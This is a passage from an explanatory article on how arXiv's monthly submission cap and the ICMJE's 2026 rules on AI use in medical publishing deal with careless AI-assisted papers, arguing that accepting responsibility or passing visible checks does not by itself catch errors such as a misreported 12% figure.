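Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions that month generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster, so not all the extra papers are careless.

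The cap limits how many papers moderators receive but does not show whether anyone reviewed them. Because a paper counts only against the person who uploads it, large collaborations will probably get around the limit by having different co-authors submit, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects. An author can also post two unchecked papers every month without exceeding the limit.

Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so a careless submission can use up half an author's monthly allowance. This gives prolific authors a modest reason to check their drafts first. Authors who find a mistake later can still replace the paper, but after the fifth version arXiv allows only one replacement a week.

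### The rules for medical journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE, 2026). *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* currently makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of AI-assisted content. Authors should not list an AI tool as an author or cite it as one. According to the blog Journal Metrics, authors must also disclose AI use when they submit, and a mention in the cover letter isn't enough.

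Under this wording, reviewing is a human duty, but there is no minimum for what the reviewer has to open or compare. Another addition from January may do more to reveal a superficial review. It states that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that editors may ask which authors had access and took part in the analysis. An editor who asks this about the reminder paper could learn that only the statistician ever opened the appointment records, which a general statement that all authors had reviewed the text would not reveal.

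### Why accepting responsibility doesn't find errors

Suppose everyone named on the reminder paper accepts full responsibility for it, but none of them compares the text with the table. The paper will still report 12%. Once someone finds the mistake, readers will know whom to contact about it.

The prospect of blame might make authors check more carefully, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. The experiment by Beck and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference. A ban from arXiv is a much bigger incentive, but no study seems to have measured its effect yet.

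Even authors who take their responsibility seriously can miss errors, as Loi did when checking an appendix against documents that also contained mistakes.

A penalty based on visible evidence also encourages authors to focus on what a moderator can see. Before submitting the reminder paper, an author worried about suspension could look up every reference and search for leftover chatbot comments in under an hour. Both checks are worth doing, but neither would reveal that the 12% came from the wrong row or that the analysis counted cancelled appointments as missed ones.
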